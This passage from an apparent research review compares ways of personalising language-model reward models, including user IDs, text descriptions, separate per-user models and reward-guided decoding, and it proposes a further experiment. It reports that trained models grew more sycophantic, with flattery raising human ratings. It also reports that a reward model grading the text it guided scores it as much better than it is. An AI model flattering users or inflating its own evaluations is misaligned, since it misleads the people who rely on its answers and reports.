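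The small margin is consistent with Chen and colleagues' analysis of PRISM, in which personal information improved predictions only slightly. Kirk and colleagues suggest that most participants shared many preferences, and that the pooled model may already have adapted to the kinds of question people asked. Each participant also made few choices, which left little data to train each person's embedding. IDs therefore helped little in this experiment at PRISM's scale, but they might help more for a person with hundreds of choices.

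Participants also picked the answer that felt most personalised to them. In 79% of rounds, this was the answer they liked best, even though two of the four models had no information about them. That an answer feels personalised is therefore poor evidence that the model used information about the participant.

### Why the prompted model came last

Much of prompting's disadvantage reflects its shorter answers. The prompted model's first answers averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 355 for the two trained models. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being the first choice.

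Applying this ratio to the 44-character gap between the prompted model and the base model gives

1.57^(−0.44) ≈ 0.82.

Based on length alone, the prompted model's odds of being chosen would therefore be 0.82 times the base model's. The actual ratio was 0.80, so the shorter answers could account for nearly all of the difference. This calculation is rough because longer answers may also have been better in other ways.

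Kirk and colleagues' own analysis supports this. After adjusting for length, they no longer detected a penalty for prompting in the first choices or the final rankings. The ID-based model kept a significant advantage over the base model, while the pooled model lost more of its advantage. The ID-based and pooled models wrote first answers of about the same length, so length does not explain the small gap between them.

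The other major difference was training. The ID-based and pooled models had learned what participants liked from tens of thousands of PRISM ratings, while the prompted model had only a description. The ID-based model scored 9.4 rating points above the prompted model. The pooled model, which had no information about individuals, scored 7.9 points above it, or about 85% of the ID-based model's lead. The experiment therefore tests the effect of training as much as the difference between IDs and text.

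Lack of information was probably not the main problem. GPT-4o's profiles drew on the same ratings as the ID embeddings, plus the participants' own statements. Yet the prompted models given these profiles scored only about 1 point higher than those given demographics alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants rated the 70-billion-parameter prompted models 6 points lower than the 8-billion-parameter ones, so a larger model did not help either. Larger reward models are also not reliably better at predicting personal preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench*, one model family's 20-billion-parameter reward model was 3 to 8 points less accurate than its 7-billion-parameter model in all three subjects.

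Kirk and colleagues caution that they did not optimise their prompts and that prompting probably works better with leading commercial models. Their result is more relevant to a developer with a small open model. For such a developer, IDs also need less compute, since an embedding takes up 10 tokens of input, compared with an average of 175 for the demographics and 581 for the versions with a profile.

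### What the training rewarded

The trained models had also become more sycophantic. GPT-5.4 graded the answers from 1 to 10 on four traits, and Kirk and colleagues estimated how much each trait affected participants' ratings with length and the other traits held constant.

| Trait | Change with training | Effect of one extra point on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | +4.88 |
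| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Acting like a friend | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Taking a clear position | −0.11 | No detectable effect |

Multiplying the two columns shows roughly how much each change contributed to the rating. More specific content accounts for about 2.2 rating points, sycophancy for 1.1 and friendliness for 0.7. The trained models' success therefore came partly from more useful answers and partly from flattery.

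These figures combine the pooled and ID-based models, so they do not show that IDs make the problem worse. But they suggest that an embedding learned from someone's ratings can encode a preference for flattery.

### Stability and acceptability

The age of the descriptions, which were two years old, probably does not explain why prompting did badly. Of the returning participants, 92% agreed that the system string they had written in 2023 still represented their preferences, although the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32% between the two studies. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% to 50% of participants.

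People may agree with their own earlier words to be polite or to seem consistent, so their edits are a useful check. About 47% changed their text, by an average of 121 characters. That is substantial for instructions that averaged about 40 words in the original study, although some edits only corrected the wording. A system that stores a description should probably let the user revise it from time to time.

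Participants also rated six sources of personal information on how useful the information would make the AI, how much control they would keep and how comfortable they would feel. The table shows the average of the three ratings.

| Source of information | Acceptability out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Instructions written by the user | 76 |
| Ratings of the AI's answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics | 61 |
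| Psychological characteristics | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements | 36 |

Self-written descriptions and embeddings learned from ratings both use sources people find acceptable. The larger difference in acceptability is between information people give on purpose and information a system collects or infers. A text profile inferred from someone's chats is easier to read than an embedding, but people may object to it more because of its source.

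### How well simulated users stand in for people

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using the participant's demographics, system string and description of their values. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

Averaged over everyone, the simulated rankings closely matched the human ones, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. They were much less accurate for individuals.

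| Who ranked the models | Same favourite as the participant | Agreement on pairs of models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, after reading the real conversations | 40% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32% | 56% |
| The participant, based on their own ratings | 69% | 79% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% |

The last column converts Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree, into the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order. If there are no ties, this share is (1 + τ)/2. The third row compares each participant's ranking with the ratings they gave in the same round, so it shows how consistently people expressed the same preference in two ways.

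The order in which GPT-4o saw the models also affected its rankings. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last model best 7% of the time, although the order was random. People showed only a slight preference for the last position.

These results weaken the evidence from Li and colleagues' test, which also relied on GPT-4o simulating PRISM users. Their judge was given some of each user's choices, so it may have been more accurate. But the difference between an ID-based and a pooled model is small and concerns individuals, where simulation is least reliable. When given the real conversations, GPT-4o ranked the pooled model above the ID-based one, while humans ranked them the other way round.

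The simulation also tests a description-based judge. GPT-4o predicted a person's preferences from text about them, without seeing any of their choices, and put 61% of pairs in the right order. A control without the description would show how much of this accuracy came from the description and how much from recognising better conversations.

### Eight methods on the same data

Dong and colleagues controlled the backbone and the data more strictly. They compared eight methods on P-SOUPS, PersonalLLM and TL;DR, and all the reward models started from Llama 2 7B. None of the methods used a stated description of the user, so the study compares ways of learning from choices without testing them against descriptions.

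The simplest personalised method tested trains a separate reward model for each person. It came second only to P-RLHF, which was up to 6% more accurate because it could also learn from other users. The separate models had about 9,000 comparisons per user in P-SOUPS, and would be unlikely to work well with PRISM's few dozen overlapping comparisons per person. When users supply a lot of data, separate models are a useful baseline, because a shared model that cannot beat them is gaining nothing from the other users.

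How much a method can gain from personalisation depends on the data. Dong and colleagues describe the room for personalisation as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the consistency of each person's choices. If a pooled model is right 70% of the time and people's inconsistency limits any model to 80%, personal information can add at most 10 points. At least one user disagreed with the others on every P-SOUPS pair, but on only 49% of TL;DR pairs. So the methods differed by as much as 36% where users strongly disagreed, while all but one performed about equally on TL;DR.

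The exception gave past choices to a 7-billion-parameter language model as plain text. It retrieved a user's three most relevant comparisons and put them in the model's prompt, and the model then predicted the new choice. This method performed close to random guessing on all three datasets. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the limits of a model of that size, and current models may do better.

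In PersonalLLM, group preference optimisation (GPO) worked best for new users. It trains a small network to predict someone's preferences from numerical representations of their past choices. With 30 to 300 comparisons, GPO approached the accuracy of separate models trained on each user's full data. Using the reward model of the most similar known user was only slightly better than using a pooled model.

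Personalising also made a reward model worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a model that was already good at both and trained it further on individual users' choices. Its safety and reasoning scores on RewardBench, a general test for reward models, fell by up to 20%. The scores fell with the two sets of simulated users but barely changed with TL;DR, where users mostly agreed.

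These were separate models for each user, so a shared model with IDs may lose a different amount. P-RLHF's generic part might preserve some general judgement, but that needs testing. A description-based model trained on people's choices could have the same loss. A prompted model keeps its original weights, so it cannot lose skills through training, although a description could still make its judgements worse.

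### When better accuracy does not improve the text

Developers usually want a reward model to improve a chatbot's answers. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more accurate personalised reward models lead to better text.

They used reward-guided decoding, which steers a language model while it writes and avoids training a separate one for each user. At each step, the language model proposes several likely next tokens, and the system picks the one with the highest value of

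ln p(token) + w × r(text so far + token),

where p is the language model's probability, r is the personalised reward and w sets how much the reward counts. Suppose that two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. The first leads by ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.51, so with w = 1 the reward must favour the second by more than 0.51 to change the choice. A reward model that has learned to compare complete answers may give poor scores to half a sentence, and one bad token can send the rest of the answer in the wrong direction.

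Rezk and colleagues built a dataset called Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and the titles they had written for them. The rejected title in each pair came from another researcher's abstract on a similar topic. They compared each generated title with the researcher's own using ROUGE-1, a score out of 100 for how many words the two have in common. The table shows results for people outside the main training data, with a 7-billion-parameter language model writing the titles.

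| How the system personalised the title | Reward model's accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No examples or reward | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, with personal weights on shared rewards | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Small personal networks, averaged | 67.3% | 45.9 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

Accuracy differed by almost 20 points, but this did not affect the titles. With language models of 3 billion parameters or more, retrieving relevant examples and putting them in the prompt worked best. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, this method scored lower than the pooled and LoRe reward models, at 40.0 compared with 41.4 for both.

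The results looked far better when each reward model scored the titles it had guided. The pooled reward model scored its guided titles above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, though the guided titles were only half a point closer to the ones people had written. A system that uses the same reward model to guide writing and to evaluate it can therefore appear to succeed while hardly changing anything that matters to the user.

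The study by Rezk and colleagues is limited because most of the words in a title depend on the abstract, which leaves little room for personal style, and because a title can be good without matching the original. They also did not train a language model on a personalised reward, which might make better use of an accurate reward model.

They also tested reward models on PRISM, for new users with about 15 choices each. On the part of the test set used for their main comparison, the pooled model was 77.9% accurate, and the best personalised method, PReF, was 74.3% accurate. The pooled model was also the most accurate on the full test set.

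Examples in the prompt worked in the titles experiment, while prompting failed in *PRISM-X*, but the two experiments used different text and measures. The titles experiment gave the model samples to imitate, while PRISM participants' prompts described their demographics or general preferences. The titles were scored with ROUGE-1, which compares a title with one the person wrote, while the PRISM participants judged the answers and tended to favour longer ones. Text may therefore be a good way to personalise writing when it shows the model what to produce, even if a reward model with embeddings is better at predicting choices.

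### The missing experiment

The table shows which of the four models each study included. A prompted model does not count as a trained description model.

| Study | Pooled | Trained with IDs or other vectors from choices | Trained with descriptions | Trained with both | Basis for judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, on PRISM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | GPT-4o playing the user |
| Kirk and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | The participants themselves |
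| Dong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Real and simulated choices |
| Rezk and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Recorded choices and the users' own titles |

No study in the table trains a description-based and an ID-based reward model on the same data and tests both on the real choices of people held out of training. PRISM has the data to do this. A developer could train all four models from one backbone on the same participants' comparisons, using each person's system string and survey answers as the description. A fifth model, conditioned on profiles inferred from the same choices the ID model uses, would separate the effect of format from the effect of source.

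For each held-out person, the models could predict the choices in three of the six conversations after seeing none, one or all of the other three. With none, the ID model would have to use its generic embedding, while the description model could use the person's text. With one or three, the ID model could fit a few weights for that person. The results would show how many choices the ID model needs before it predicts better than the description model, and whether using both an embedding and a description is better at every stage.

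The experiment would need many predictions to detect a small difference. Suppose that the ID and description models disagree on 20% of pairs and that their true accuracies differ by 1.5 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the test needs about

0.20 × (2.8 / 0.015)² ≈ 7,000 independent comparisons.

Holding out 300 PRISM participants and testing three conversations from each would provide 900 opening prompts. Each prompt has four rated answers, which contain at most three independent comparisons, so the test would have about 2,700 comparisons, which is too few. Repeating the training with a different group held out each time, until all 1,396 participants with usable data had been tested, would give about 12,500. That may be barely enough, because choices by the same person are not fully independent.
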